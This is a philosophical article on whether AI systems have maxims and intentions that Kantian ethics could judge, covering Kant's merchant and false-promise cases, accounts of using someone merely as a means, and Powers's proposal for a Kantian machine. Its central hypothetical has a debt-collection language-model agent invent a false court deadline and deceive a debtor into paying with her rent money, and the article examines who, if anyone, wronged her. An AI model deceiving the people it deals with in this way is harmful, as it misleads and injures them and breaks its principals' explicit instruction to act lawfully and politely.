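# Whether AI systems act on maxims and intentions as Kantian ethics requires

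## Kant's test and the systems it would judge

Kantian ethics is the body of moral theory based on the work of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804). Kantians judge an action by the principle the agent acted on and the end the agent had in view, not by its results. They also hold that nobody may use another person merely as a means, however much good it would do.

Everyone assumes that human beings act on principles and for ends, but nobody can assume this of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Programs now write letters, negotiate prices and carry out long tasks without supervision, and what they do to people can look very much like what Kant condemned. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system has a principle of action or an intention that a Kantian could judge. An intention here means something the system aims at, as an end or as a means to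 one, rather than something it merely foresees.

### The shopkeeper's maxim

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, so that a child pays no more than anybody else. Kant denies that this is enough to credit the merchant with honesty, because a fixed price is also good for business, and a prudent merchant would keep to it for that reason alone. Such a merchant does what duty requires, which Kant calls acting in conformity with duty. For Kant, the action would have moral worth only if the merchant acted from duty, charging the fair price because fairness requires it.

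The two merchants differ in their maxims, the principles on which they act. Kant calls a maxim a subjective principle because it belongs to the person who acts on it, whereas a moral law is a principle on which every rational being ought to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, gives the form of a maxim as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E the end. The prudent merchant's maxim would be "I will charge the usual price when a customer does not know the prices, in order to keep my good name."

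Mandle (2023), in *Maxims*, argues that a maxim must include not only a deed and an end but also what Kant called the incentive, the feature that makes the deed or the end seem worth pursuing to the agent. Kant's next example is the evidence. Most people stay alive because they like being alive, but someone who has lost all taste for life through grief may go on living because it is a duty. Both preserve their lives, and both do it for its own sake, yet Kant finds moral worth only in the grieving person's conduct, so their maxims must differ in something besides deed and end.

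The prudent merchant still does nothing wrong; Kant only withholds moral esteem from him. Whether an action is permissible is a separate question from whether it has moral worth, and the objection that a machine could never act from duty addresses only moral worth. But permissibility also depends on a maxim, and maxims are hard to identify. Kant thought that nobody ever observes one directly, even in themselves, and that the most searching self-examination may miss a hidden motive of self-love. Mandle notes that the examples in the *Groundwork* avoid this problem by stipulation: Kant simply tells the reader what the merchant's maxim is. With real merchants and real software, any maxim has to be inferred.

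Kant also put a condition on who can have a maxim. Everything in nature obeys laws, but he held that only rational beings can act on their own idea of a law, and he called this ability a will. A merchant can act on a principle he has in mind, while a stone falls without any notion of gravity. It is not obvious whether a program that contains its rules as lines of text, and runs through them, meets Kant's condition.

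### The false promise

Kant called the supreme principle of morality the categorical imperative. It is categorical because it binds people whatever they want, while a hypothetical imperative ("if you want to keep your customers, charge fairly") binds only people who have that goal. Kant worded the categorical imperative in several ways and applied two of these versions to the same example, a man who needs a loan.

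The man "knows very well that he will not be able to pay" and that nobody will lend him anything without a firm promise. His maxim is that whenever he believes he is short of money, he will borrow some and "promise to pay it back", although he knows that "this will never happen".

Under the Formula of Universal Law, one may act only on a maxim that one can at the same time will as a law for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, sets this out as a procedure. The agent states the maxim, then recasts it as a law of nature by which everyone in those circumstances necessarily acts that way. The agent then asks whether they can conceive of acting on the maxim in such a world and, if so, whether they could rationally will to do it there.

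The maxim of the false promise cannot be conceived as a universal law. If everyone short of money promised whatever was convenient, and everyone knew it, no lender would believe them, but the man's plan needs a lender who believes him. As a law, his maxim "would make impossible the promise and the end one might have in making it". Kant objects that the man must suppose both that a practice of promising exists for him to exploit and that there is none, not that a world without promises would be unpleasant. A maxim that fails in this way gives rise to a perfect duty, which allows no exceptions for the sake of inclination. A maxim of never helping anyone can be conceived as a universal law, but it fails because nobody who will sometimes need help can rationally will a world where no one helps. From this Kant draws a looser duty to help others sometimes and to some extent.

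The Formula of Humanity, the wording that most people find easier to like, requires one to use humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*, explains "humanity" here as the capacity to act on rational principles and to set ends independently of inclination, rather than as the human species. A person is an end in the way one's own safety usually is, as something one does not act against, whatever else one is pursuing. This differs from an end that one tries to bring about, such as a new house.

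Using another person is often innocent. *Treating Persons as Means*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that waiters use customers to get tips and customers use waiters to get dinner. A passenger who boards a bus to cross town also uses the driver. Kant objects to using someone "merely" as a means. He writes that the man who makes a false promise to get a loan "wills to make use of another human being merely as means", because the lender "cannot possibly be in harmony with my way of conducting myself toward him" and so does not share the end of the action. The lender thinks he is making a loan, but the borrower's end is to get the money and keep it.

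That is nearly all the explanation Kant offers. It points towards consent, but Kleingeld observes that it does not settle whether what matters is that the lender has not consented, could not rationally consent, or had no chance to give or withhold consent because of the deception. Rival accounts of "merely as a means" have developed because Kant left this open.

Applying either formula requires examining a maxim that includes an end, and a record of behaviour alone is not enough. The record "He asked for a loan, promised to repay it, and did not" could describe a liar or an honest borrower who went bankrupt.

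### How three kinds of system come to act

Engineers describe what a system does with two terms, "policy" and "objective", that sound a little like Kant's "maxim" and "end". A policy is the rule, written or learned, that determines what the system does in each situation. An objective is the quantity that people train or instruct the system to increase. The engineers' terms may not correspond to Kant's, because they refer to rather different things in different systems, as the example of chasing unpaid bills will show.

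In a hand-written rule system, a programmer decides beforehand what the computer will do in every case. A billing program, for example, might send letter A when a bill is thirty days late and letter B when it is sixty days late. The policy is the list of rules, and anyone who can read code can read it. The objective may appear nowhere in the program. The programmer chose the letters to get the firm paid, but the computer would keep sending them even if every debtor ignored them.

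Nobody writes such a list for a system trained by reward, or reinforcement learning. Suppose the system can choose among ten letters. At first it chooses more or less at random. After each choice it receives a number, the reward, such as the sum the debtor pays within a week. The training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers so that choices followed by high rewards become more probable in similar situations. After many thousands of rounds the system has a policy, often written π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. The objective, the expected total reward, is used during training. An engineer can afterwards cut off the reward signal, and the finished policy will send letters as before. If the most frightening letter brings in the most money, the system will come to favour it without anyone having decided that it should.

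A language-model agent is built on a large language model, a program that developers first train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then train it with sample conversations and rewards to answer questions and follow instructions. By itself, the model only produces text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompts, passes the model's output to tools such as an email program, and feeds the results back in, repeating this loop of reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering each step. An agent set to collect bills might read a debtor's file, write out considerations for and against a course of action (its stated reasoning), then send a letter and deal with the reply the next day.

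The model, the harness and the firm's instructions jointly determine such an agent's policy, so a manager who rewrites one sentence of the instructions changes the policy without changing the model. The agent's objective could be success at predicting text, the score in later training, or whatever quantity is specified in the instructions, such as money recovered this month.

Developers can also train models on moral principles. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) describes language models trained on written constitutions, one of them based on a basic version of Kant's ethics. If a model trained on that constitution behaves as a Kantian would, its behaviour alone will not show whether it acts from those principles or only in conformity with them, as in the merchant's case.

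Calling an AI system an agent does not settle whether it acts on maxims. Van Duijn and colleagues define agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt their action policy. This definition is sensible for engineers, but it does not require an agent to have reasons for what it does, so a thermostat that learns its owner's habits would qualify.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

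Machine ethics is the study of how machines could follow or reason about moral principles. Much of its vocabulary comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who distinguished four kinds of ethical agent in 2006. His scheme is still in use. Czyszczoń (2025), for example, reassesses its value for regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* begins with the least demanding category, the ethical-impact agent, which is anything whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design. Examples are a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a device that warns a pilot that the ground is near. Vice can also be built in, as in Moor's example of a computer that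 sends spam because of a virus. An explicit ethical agent has general principles, adjusts them to the situation and resolves conflicts between them reasonably. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which consult three laws before they act, are explicit ethical agents. Full ethical agents can make moral judgements across a wide range of situations and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, the property of having thoughts that are about something. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

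Moor wanted the field to aim for explicit agents, since full ones might never exist and implicit ones were not enough. Explicit agents, he wrote, act "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". This is very nearly Kant's distinction, but Moor requires less. Kant's merchant acts from duty only if duty motivates him. Moor's robot has to take in the relevant information and process it acceptably, as a chess program does without being conscious of chess, and it can establish its competence by offering good justifications. In an earlier version of the argument, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor requires even less, saying that an explicit agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them. A Kantian should object to "as if", because the prudent merchant also acts as if he had a principle of honesty.

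Moor also granted that the line between implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and language-model agents are hard to place. They can discuss the ethics of debt collection fluently, which makes them look explicit. But if they behave well only because training has made them unlikely to write certain collection letters, "implicit" seems the better word.

### A debt and a false deadline

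Suppose that a firm buys unpaid bills and uses a language-model agent to collect them. A manager instructs the agent to recover as much as possible this month, be polite, and keep within the law. The agent reads the file of a debtor who owes €600 and emails her that Friday is the last day to pay before the firm takes her to court. No human reads the email before it is sent. Nobody at the firm has set such a deadline, the file doesn't contain one, and the firm has no plan to sue. The debtor believes the email and pays on Thursday with money she had put aside for rent.

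This reverses Kant's example, since the lie now comes from the creditor's side. The debtor does owe the €600, so the firm gets only what it had a claim to. But she lost the chance to decide, on true information, when to pay and which bill to pay first.

If a human clerk had invented the deadline, the maxim would be easy to state: when a debtor is slow, I will make up a deadline to get the money sooner. If every collector did this and everyone knew it, no debtor would believe a deadline, and the trick would stop working. The debtor also could not have agreed to this treatment, because it worked only as long as she did not know the deadline was invented. Most Kantians would readily say that the clerk used her merely as a means.

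But the agent, not a clerk, wrote the email. It may even have stated in its reasoning that a deadline would speed up payment, but whether that statement expresses a maxim, or affected what the agent then wrote, is a further question. The manager wanted money, asked for lawful conduct and never thought of a deadline. The developers who trained the model had never heard of the firm or the debtor, though their training may have made emails of this sort more likely. The firm has the €600. Perhaps one of them used the debtor merely as a means, or several did so together. It is also possible that nobody did, and that what happened to her has to be described in some other way.

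## What using someone merely as a means requires of the user

Using a person merely as a means requires using that person, so the mere-means test involves two questions. The first is whether the agent used the other person at all. The second is what made that use "merely" use, since a passenger also uses a bus driver and does nothing wrong. Both questions are easy to answer for a clerk who invents a deadline, but harder for the language-model agent that wrote to the debtor, because either question may presuppose someone with ends and maxims.

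The philosophers discussed below wrote about human beings and do not discuss software. Each application of their accounts to the debt-collection agent therefore goes beyond what they wrote, and some of them might reject it.

### Using

A person can benefit from someone without using them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a runner enjoys the singing of a stranger walking along her usual route, but she does not use the stranger. An earlier proposal by Samuel Kerstein, who wrote that entry, is too broad. Under it, an agent uses another person whenever she intentionally does something to that person to secure an end of her own. An usher who shoves a spectator aside to reach a child slipping through a balcony railing meets this condition, but she does not use the spectator, who was only in her way.

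Under Kerstein's later condition, an agent uses another person if she intentionally does something to or with that person in order to realize her end, and also intends the person's presence or participation to contribute to it. The bus passenger meets this condition because he intends the driver's driving to get him across town, but the usher doesn't, because he has no such intention for the spectator. An agent can use someone's knowledge, body or feelings, as when a politician uses constituents' fear of crime to win support for more spending on law enforcement.

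Kerstein's condition refers to intention twice but never to maxims. Merely foreseeing an effect on someone is not enough to meet the condition. For example, a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers, knowing that bystanders will be hurt, does not use the bystanders, though that doesn't make the bombing permissible. A machine with intentions could therefore satisfy it without having any standing principle of action, and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of intention that a machine might meet.

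On Kleingeld's account, whether an agent uses another person depends on the agent's practical reasoning, the reasoning from ends and principles to what to do. The agent uses the other person if and only if, in the reasoning that underlies the action, that person serves to realize or promote the agent's ends. In her example, a woman at a music festival after dark wants to rest without sitting in the mud, so she sits down on what she thinks is a large bag. It is actually a man who has drunk himself into a coma. The woman does not use the man in Kant's sense, because in her own reasoning she is using a bag, even though an outside narrator might say that she is using him as a seat.

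Kleingeld defends this reading from Kant's text. Kant addresses the Formula of Humanity to an agent ("So act that you use..."), and when he explains his examples, he refers to what the agent "wills" and "has in mind". Kleingeld also rejects any purely causal reading. If someone buys food for a sleeping friend, the buyer has served one of the friend's ends, but the friend has not used anyone.

The difference between Kerstein and Kleingeld matters more for software than for people. Kleingeld takes maxims to be the general premises of practical reasoning, so on her account anyone who uses another person has maxims. A system with intentions but no general principles could therefore count as using a debtor under Kerstein's condition but not under Kleingeld's.

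Melissa Seymour Fahmy, another Kant scholar, objects to Kleingeld's condition even for human cases. A thief need not think about the owner, she argues, so the owner may play no part in the thief's reasoning. Yet Kant counted attacks on property among the ways of using people merely as means. In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, Kleingeld (2024) answers that property is so closely connected to its owner that anyone who takes and uses a person's bag uses the person, much as if he had taken a kidney.

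One difficulty with that answer is that the thief now uses an owner he never thinks about, while the woman at the festival does not use a man she is sitting on. The difference is presumably that the thief knows the bag belongs to somebody, while the woman has no idea that anybody is there. If this is right (Kleingeld does not put it this way), an agent can use someone who is not a step in its plan, but only if it has some grasp that it is dealing with a person or with something that belongs to one. A debt-collection system might hold nothing about the debtor except a string of numbers that predicts payment, and it is hard to say whether such a system is in the thief's position or the woman's.

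The simplest software has no practical reasoning at all, unlike the woman, whose reasoning left out the man. When a hand-written billing program sends a sterner letter on the sixtieth day, an observer may say that it uses the debtor's fear to get the firm paid, but this is only a description from outside. A policy trained by reward is a harder case. Debtors' fear helped to shape it, since frightening letters brought in money during training. That explains how the policy arose, but it does not show that the finished system intends anyone's fear to contribute to anything.

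The language-model agent comes closest. Its stated reasoning may have included the thought that a deadline would make this debtor pay sooner. In that reasoning, the debtor has the role Kleingeld describes, since her belief promotes the end of getting the money. If the thought was part of the practical reasoning that led to the email, the agent used her. But if the agent would have written the same email whatever its stated reasoning, that reasoning is poor evidence that it used her.

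### Merely

Most accounts of what it means to use someone "merely" as a means rely on consent. They differ on what the other person must be able to consent to, and on whether the fault lies in the agent or in the victim's situation.

According to O'Neill (2004), in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, someone uses another person merely as a means by involving them in a plan to which they could not, even in principle, consent. A bank teller and a customer use each other, but both consent to their parts. The victim of a false promise can't consent to the promisor's plan because he hides his real maxim from her.

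O'Neill's test thus examines a maxim. She holds that anyone who acts intentionally has at least one and can state it on reflection, though not always honestly. The test applies to the real intention, not a "prettified version" of it. If a couple practise neither celibacy nor contraception and insist that they never meant to have more children, nobody believes them, because people's intentions normally include the predictable results of what they do. O'Neill accepts that Kantian ethics "can only assess intentional acts", whereas utilitarians, who judge actions by the happiness they produce, can assess anything that has consequences. Kantian ethics applies most readily to individuals, although she would extend it to corporations, governments and student unions, which have procedures for making decisions.

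Kleingeld thinks this kind of test counts too many cases as using someone merely as a means. Suppose a bystander whose maxim is never to help others lets a swimmer drown. The swimmer, who wants help, cannot agree to that maxim, so it seems to follow that the bystander used the swimmer merely as a means, though he did not use the swimmer at all. Kleingeld is objecting to a version of the test in which O'Neill asks about everyone an action affects. The objection may not apply to the version about involving people in a scheme, since the bystander has no scheme that involves the swimmer.

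Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, asks whether the other person can assent to the agent's way of acting. To assent, the person must know what is going on, which deception prevents, and have some power over it, which coercion prevents. Korsgaard means "can" strictly. If a lender sees through a false promise to repay and hands over the money anyway, he is making a gift or pretending to accept the promise, not actually accepting it. This suggests a test. If what the agent is trying to do could not really be happening once the victim knew about it and was able to stop it, then nobody can assent to it.

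The false deadline easily fails this test. If the debtor had known that the firm had no plan to sue and had still paid on Thursday, she would simply have been paying a bill.

Kleingeld objects that Korsgaard's criterion rules out too little. Suppose a surgeon kills a healthy person and uses the organs to save five patients. A radical altruist could consent to this, and the surgeon's action would still be the removal of organs to save five people. Since consent is possible, Korsgaard's criterion seems to clear the surgeon even when the victim is unwilling. Korsgaard's own paper contains an answer: "You cannot wrest from me what I freely give to you." If the surgeon's action is taking organs by force, no one can assent to it. The verdict then depends on how one describes the action, and Korsgaard describes actions by what the agent is "trying to do".

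This makes it awkward to extend Korsgaard's test to machines, although one of her images seems to fit them well. She writes that the false promiser works out which levers to pull to get the desired result from the victim: "Your reason is worked, like a machine." Reward training does something close to this when it identifies which letters get which debtors to pay, but in Korsgaard's example someone is pulling the levers.

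*Consent and the Mere Means Principle* sorts such accounts by whether they focus on the person being used or on the agent's maxim, and it places both O'Neill and Korsgaard in the second group. It borrows a case from Kerstein in which a passenger asks a cab driver for a ride to the airport, not knowing that somebody has hypnotized the driver into believing that he cannot turn down any request. If we look only at the driver, the passenger seems to use him merely as a means, because he could not have refused. But the passenger's maxim may well include finding another cab if the driver objects, and there is nothing wrong with that maxim.

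Kerstein's encyclopedia entry presents the possible-consent test without mentioning maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Treating Persons as Means* acknowledge this departure from O'Neill and remark that what Kant means by a maxim is notoriously difficult to specify. The omission matters little when the user is human, but it may decide whether a program can use someone merely as a means, because without maxims one can apply the test by looking only at the victim.

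On the simplest test of that sort, an agent uses someone merely as a means if the agent uses them without their actual consent. Defenders can exclude consent that rests on deceit or manipulation, so the debtor's payment would not count as agreement. Kleingeld argues against the test with the case of a genocidal dictator who picks members of the group she is exterminating for dangerous medical experiments. One victim, an extreme utilitarian, genuinely consents because he thinks the benefits to humanity outweigh his own agony. The dictator never cared whether anyone would consent, and she laughs at him. By this test, she uses every victim merely as a means except him, although she treats them all with the same indifference and for the same end.

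Kleingeld concludes that the fault must lie in how the agent reasons. On her account, use becomes mere use exactly when the agent does not make it depend, as a matter of moral principle, on whether the other person actually and genuinely consents to serving that end in that way. The dictator therefore uses all her victims merely as means, including the willing one. She would still do so if she took only volunteers because she found this funny. Claudia Blöser offered as a counterexample a dictator who restricts herself to willing victims, apparently to avoid resistance. Kleingeld replied in 2024 that a dictator who prefers volunteers for convenience does not make their consent a condition "as a matter of moral principle."

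The same reply deals with agents who are mistaken about consent. Immanuela, a careful medical researcher, intends to use only subjects who have consented, but one subject's identical twin has impersonated her and signed the form. Maleficent, another researcher, goes ahead without consent, unaware that her subjects have given it to her own twin, who did not share the records. Kleingeld judges that Maleficent used her subjects merely as means and that Immanuela did not. An honest false belief excuses the agent, but a culpable one does not, as when a man ignores visible signs that a woman does not want sex with him.

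Fahmy doubts that consent can settle these questions in general, not only in cases of theft. One of her cases is a jogger who collapses unconscious in a park. The jogger cannot consent to anything, so a consent-based criterion seems to imply that a stranger who revives her uses her merely as a means. In Fahmy's own account, one person uses another merely as a means if and only if the use violates a duty owed to the person used. Consent then matters only when the duty is one that consent can lift. The drawback, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is that such an account can be no clearer than the moral notions in it, so applying it requires already knowing what people owe each other.

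Kleingeld first replied that the rescuer doesn't use the jogger at all, because saving her is the end and resuscitation is the means. In 2024 she added that rescuers may presume consent until something, such as a living will, shows otherwise. This seems a reasonable fix, but it helps less with a case from the philosopher G. A. Cohen that Kerstein brings against all such accounts. In it, a woman stands so that another person's body keeps the light out of her eyes. She has not asked the other person, and it would be odd to presume an answer, but it is hard to believe that she has done anything wrong. Fahmy's account handles this case better, because the woman seems to owe nobody a duty not to stand there.

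### Applying the accounts to a system without maxims

If a human clerk had sent the email, all of these accounts would lead to the same verdict, assuming the ordinary duty not to deceive. When the sender is a machine, their verdicts differ, and how they differ depends on what the machine lacks. It may have neither intentions nor maxims, like the billing program. Or it may pursue ends and reason about how to reach them but have no moral principles, which is how some people think of language-model agents. The table lists each account's verdict on the false deadline in both cases. These verdicts are inferences from the accounts, not statements by the philosophers named.

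| Account | The system has no intentions or maxims | The system reasons from ends but has no moral principles |
|---|---|---|
| O’Neill | No verdict, because there is no maxim to examine | Mere use: the debtor could not consent to the maxim |
| Korsgaard | No verdict, because the system is not trying to do anything | Mere use: the threat works only through her ignorance |
| Bare actual consent | Mere use only if "using" means no more than causing | Mere use: she did not agree to this |
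| Kleingeld | No violation, because the system uses nobody | Mere use, as is every other use the system makes of people |
| Fahmy | No violation, because the system uses nobody | Mere use only if the system owes her a duty |

O'Neill's test depends on whether the debtor could consent to the maxim, so it can't be applied to the billing program, which has no maxim. This doesn't show that the program's treatment of the debtor is acceptable. One could try to apply O'Neill's extension to agencies by treating the program's rules as a decision-making procedure, though corporations and student unions have members who deliberate and vote, while the program has only rules.

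Kleingeld's account works differently because her condition for "merely" is negative. An agent satisfies it by failing to make the use conditional on consent. Anything without principles fails to do that, so the billing program satisfies the condition. Whether the program uses someone merely as a means therefore depends on whether it uses anyone at all. It does not, because using someone requires practical reasoning and the program does none.

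Suppose a system can reason practically well enough to use people but has no moral principles. On Kleingeld's account, it uses everyone merely as a means, including people who gladly agree. Developers could add a check that stops the agent from phoning debtors at work without their consent. The agent would then use consent only as a filter, like the dictator who takes only volunteers. It would still have no moral principle of its own, even if the developers added the check on principle.

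Even given this result, the agent's actions may be permissible. Kleingeld separates the outward action from the reasoning behind it, as Kant did with the merchant. In her example, a man revives a collapsed jogger only to become famous. He uses her merely as a means, yet reviving her is permissible. Likewise, an agent that telephones only people who have agreed may do only what a decent clerk would do, but it would be wrong to credit the agent with respect for them.

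On Fahmy's account, a user treats someone "merely" as a means only if the user owes that person a duty. Only a moral agent, a being that has duties and can be responsible for its acts, can owe one. A system that is not a moral agent might therefore act on a maxim, reason about debtors and fully intend their fear to make them pay, and still not use them merely as means, because it owes them nothing.

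The remaining possibility is to leave the agent out and test only for consent. The debtor did not agree to pay under a false threat, whatever the sender had in mind. The test still contains the word "uses", though, and to apply it to the billing program, one has to read that word causally as well, so that the program used her if her belief was one of the steps by which the money arrived. Computer scientists have built a formal version of the two-part test around causes and goals, which shows that one can make such notions precise. But if use is defined only by causes, the woman at the festival uses the man beneath her, and perhaps the runner uses the singer. The result could be a useful standard for how people may be treated, but it is no longer a test of whether anybody used anybody merely as a means in Kant's sense.

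### Not violating the prohibition and complying with it

The statement that a system did not use anyone merely as a means can be true because the system complied with the prohibition on doing so or because it used no one at all. According to Kleingeld, an agent who uses another person complies by making the use, as a matter of moral principle, conditional on consent. Immanuela does this, whereas the billing program avoids violating the prohibition only because it uses no one. Kant addresses the Formula of Humanity to "you" as an agent, as Kleingeld stresses in her 2024 reply, so anything he could not be addressing can neither obey nor disobey it.

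A developer's claim that its product never uses people merely as means could be true and still give customers no reassurance. The less a system resembles an agent, the easier it is for the claim to be true, regardless of what the system does to people.

Kleingeld does allow some judgments about actions without knowledge of the agent's particular maxim. An action is strictly prohibited if people can perform it only by using others merely as means. Her examples include stealing, deceiving, and taking organs from an unsuspecting person. Inventing a deadline to frighten a debtor into paying looks like another. One could therefore say that no person may send an email like the agent's on purpose, without settling what goes on inside the agent. That gives engineers a reason to prevent such emails, but it doesn't make the agent a wrongdoer, because the prohibited actions are defined by how people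 who perform them must be treating others in their reasoning.

### Whether the debtor was wronged

Somebody may have wronged the debtor even if nobody used her. Oliver Sensen, another of Kleingeld's critics, objected that her account of mere use would not rule out running a mine whose chemical runoff poisons a neighbour's well. Kleingeld replied that we need to know more than the harm. An owner who deliberately treats the neighbour's land as a convenient dump uses her merely as a means. A negligent owner, acting on a maxim of indifference, does not use her but still violates the Formula of Humanity, because he fails to treat her as an end. The poisoning may also have been an accident.

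This answer works only if the formula also protects people whom nobody is using, and *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* (2022) questions whether Kleingeld is entitled to say that it does. Kant's sentence applies the verb "use" to both the ban on mere use and the demand to treat people as ends. If the ban covers only people we use, the demand should too, and we would have no positive duties to anyone else. The paper proposes keeping "use" for the ban and reading the demand as one about how we treat people. In her 2024 reply, Kleingeld comes close to agreeing, since she allows that "treating" may be the right word for our attitude to others as ends. On that reading, the debtor may have a complaint even if no one used her.

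Japa Pallikkathayil, whose account the encyclopedia's notes describe, would reach that conclusion differently. For her, one person treats another merely as a means by violating the other's rights or expressing a denial of the other's equal standing, and can do either without using them. A fleeing criminal who violently pushes a passer-by out of his way would be an example. The notes include the objection that this has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by "just using" someone, and Kant's own examples do involve use. Still, the account fits part of the debtor's situation. Much of what is objectionable in the email is that it took from her a decision that was hers to make, whether or not its sender had a plan for her.

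Even these wider accounts require somebody to be at fault. The careless mine owner had a maxim of indifference, and the criminal chose to push. A natural spring that poisoned the same well would harm the neighbour just as much without wronging them. If the language-model agent has no maxims, whether the debtor was wronged depends on whether the people behind it were careless, indifferent or merely unlucky. If they took every reasonable care, she has given up her rent money because of a falsehood, but so far nobody has wronged her on any of the Kantian accounts that focus on the one who acts. That could change on Monday if the manager reads the email and decides not to tell her that the deadline was false.

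## Powers's proposal for a Kantian machine

On several of these accounts, only something that reasons from its own principles can use a debtor merely as a means. One response is to try to build a machine that reasons this way. Thomas Powers, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, asked how a computer might run Kant's universal-law test on the actions it was considering. He sketched an answer in a symposium paper, *Deontological Machine Ethics* (Powers 2005), and developed it in a six-page journal article, *Prospects for a Kantian machine* (Powers 2006). Sanwoolu (2025) counts this work among the first studies of artificial morality within Kant's ethics.

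### What Powers wanted from the machine

People can use tools to do good or harm, such as calming a riot with a television broadcast or killing someone with a hammer. A computer that does good because its programmer intended it to is still rather like these tools. In the version of the article reprinted as *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), Powers wanted to go further and have machines that are ethical "in themselves". He thought they would need "something like practical reasoning" that leads to morally relevant action.

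Powers's standard for the machine was lower than this suggests. He thought the central question of machine ethics was whether a machine could exhibit "a simulacrum of ethical deliberation", meaning a likeness of it. He wrote that it would be "no slight to the machine if all it achieves is a simulacrum", because a great many humans may do no better.

This is fair as a remark about performance. But even the prudent merchant acts on a maxim, whereas a machine that only simulates practical reasoning might reach all the right verdicts without acting on one. Sanwoolu classes Powers's machines as explicit ethical agents in Moor's sense, because they would detect and evaluate morally relevant information to guide their behaviour. Kleingeld's account of using someone requires actual practical reasoning behind the action, so simulating it may not be enough.

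### Why rules, and why universal law

Powers chose a rule-based theory because it generates duties or rules for action, and rules are "computationally tractable", meaning roughly that a computer can handle them with a manageable amount of work. The obvious alternative was utilitarianism, which he described as essentially arithmetic, since the agent calculates the prospective utility of each possible action for everyone affected and picks the action with the highest total. Computers are well suited to arithmetic, but the machine would first have to forecast how each action would affect everyone. Singh, who later programmed a version of Kant's test, argues in *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) that Kant's theory is a good choice partly because it needs little data about the world.

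Powers chose the Formula of Universal Law because it offers a procedure that can be formalized. The Formula of Humanity is harder to formalize because a program would have to identify persons and distinguish using them as means from using them merely as means. In *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, McDonald (2022) doubts that a computer could do either without ethical insight. If Kant's formulas are equivalent, as he claimed, a machine that applied the universal-law test correctly would also avoid using people merely as means, without being explicitly programmed to do so.

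The argument from tractability is weaker than it looks because the Formula of Universal Law is a test for rules. A computer can easily follow a rule such as "Send letter B after sixty days", but to test the rule it must work out what would happen if everyone followed it. How hard that is depends on the kind of reasoning the machine uses. Powers considered three kinds, which he called mere consistency, commonsense practical reasoning and coherency.

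### Mere consistency

On the simplest view, the machine deduces what to do directly from facts. It takes the maxim of a prospective action, checks whether the maxim is consistent, and classifies the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, match this view with deontic logic, which adds an operator O, read as "it is obligatory that", to ordinary logic. An act A is obligatory if O(A) holds, forbidden if O(not-A) holds, and permissible if O(not-A) does not hold.

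Kant's false promise shows how little a bare consistency check can do. One way to set out the case, which is not Powers's own derivation, uses four statements:

- The maxim as a law: everyone who is short of money promises to repay a loan and does not repay it.
- The man's plan: he is short of money and gets a loan by making this promise.
- A fact about trust: if everyone short of money breaks such promises, no lender believes them.
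- A fact about lending: a lender who does not believe the promise does not lend.

The law and the plan do not contradict each other, so a program that contained only these two statements would let the maxim pass. If the two facts about lenders are added, it follows that the man gets no loan, which contradicts his plan. The contradiction therefore depends on facts that are not part of the maxim.

Powers saw this danger in 2005, warning that the test might be vacuous because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims, such as "I will promise and not promise". He suggested adding subsidiary maxims and other "buttressing" rules to the test, which could include the facts about lenders.

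Sorting actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory is also harder than deontic logic suggests. According to McDonald, Powers pointed out that the Formula of Universal Law, understood as a constraint, identifies only what is forbidden. In deontic logic, repaying a loan is obligatory if not repaying it is forbidden. But Kant's test applies to maxims, and people fail to repay loans on many different maxims. "I will not repay when the lender has cancelled the debt" passes, so the failure of another maxim of not repaying doesn't show that repaying is always obligatory. A pass doesn't show that an action is permissible either, unless the programmer decides that whatever the machine has not found to be forbidden is allowed.

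McDonald thinks the Formula of Humanity would help with obligations because it also requires us to further other people's ends as far as we can. That would give the machine some positive duties, but only if someone could program the formula.

### Commonsense rules with exceptions

Most of what people know about promises is true only in normal cases. Lenders usually believe a borrower who promises to repay, but not if they know that he has cheated three other lenders. In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when one adds more. With a nonmonotonic logic, a reasoner may have to withdraw a conclusion after learning a new fact. Powers's commonsense view uses such a logic, and Dyoub and colleagues say the version that suits it is the default logic of the computer scientist Raymond Reiter.

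A default rule has three parts: a condition, something that must be consistent with everything the machine knows, and a conclusion. For the loan, the rule could be:

promises to repay : the lender believes it / the lender believes it

If someone promises to repay a lender, the machine may therefore conclude that the lender believes the promise, unless known facts rule that out.

Suppose the machine applies this rule twice. Given only the facts of the ordinary world, it concludes that the lender believes the man and that he gets his money. The programmer then adds the universal law, under which everyone short of money makes such promises and breaks them, and everyone knows this. The machine now has to withdraw its conclusion that the lender believes the man, and therefore also its conclusion that he gets the money. This is close to Kant's point that the liar relies on trust, which his maxim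 would destroy if it became a universal law.

The machine's verdict is also open to revision. If the borrower and the lender turn out to be actors rehearsing a play, neither is deceiving the other, and the machine should withdraw its objection. Dyoub and colleagues call such circumstances "defeating conditions to a maxim".

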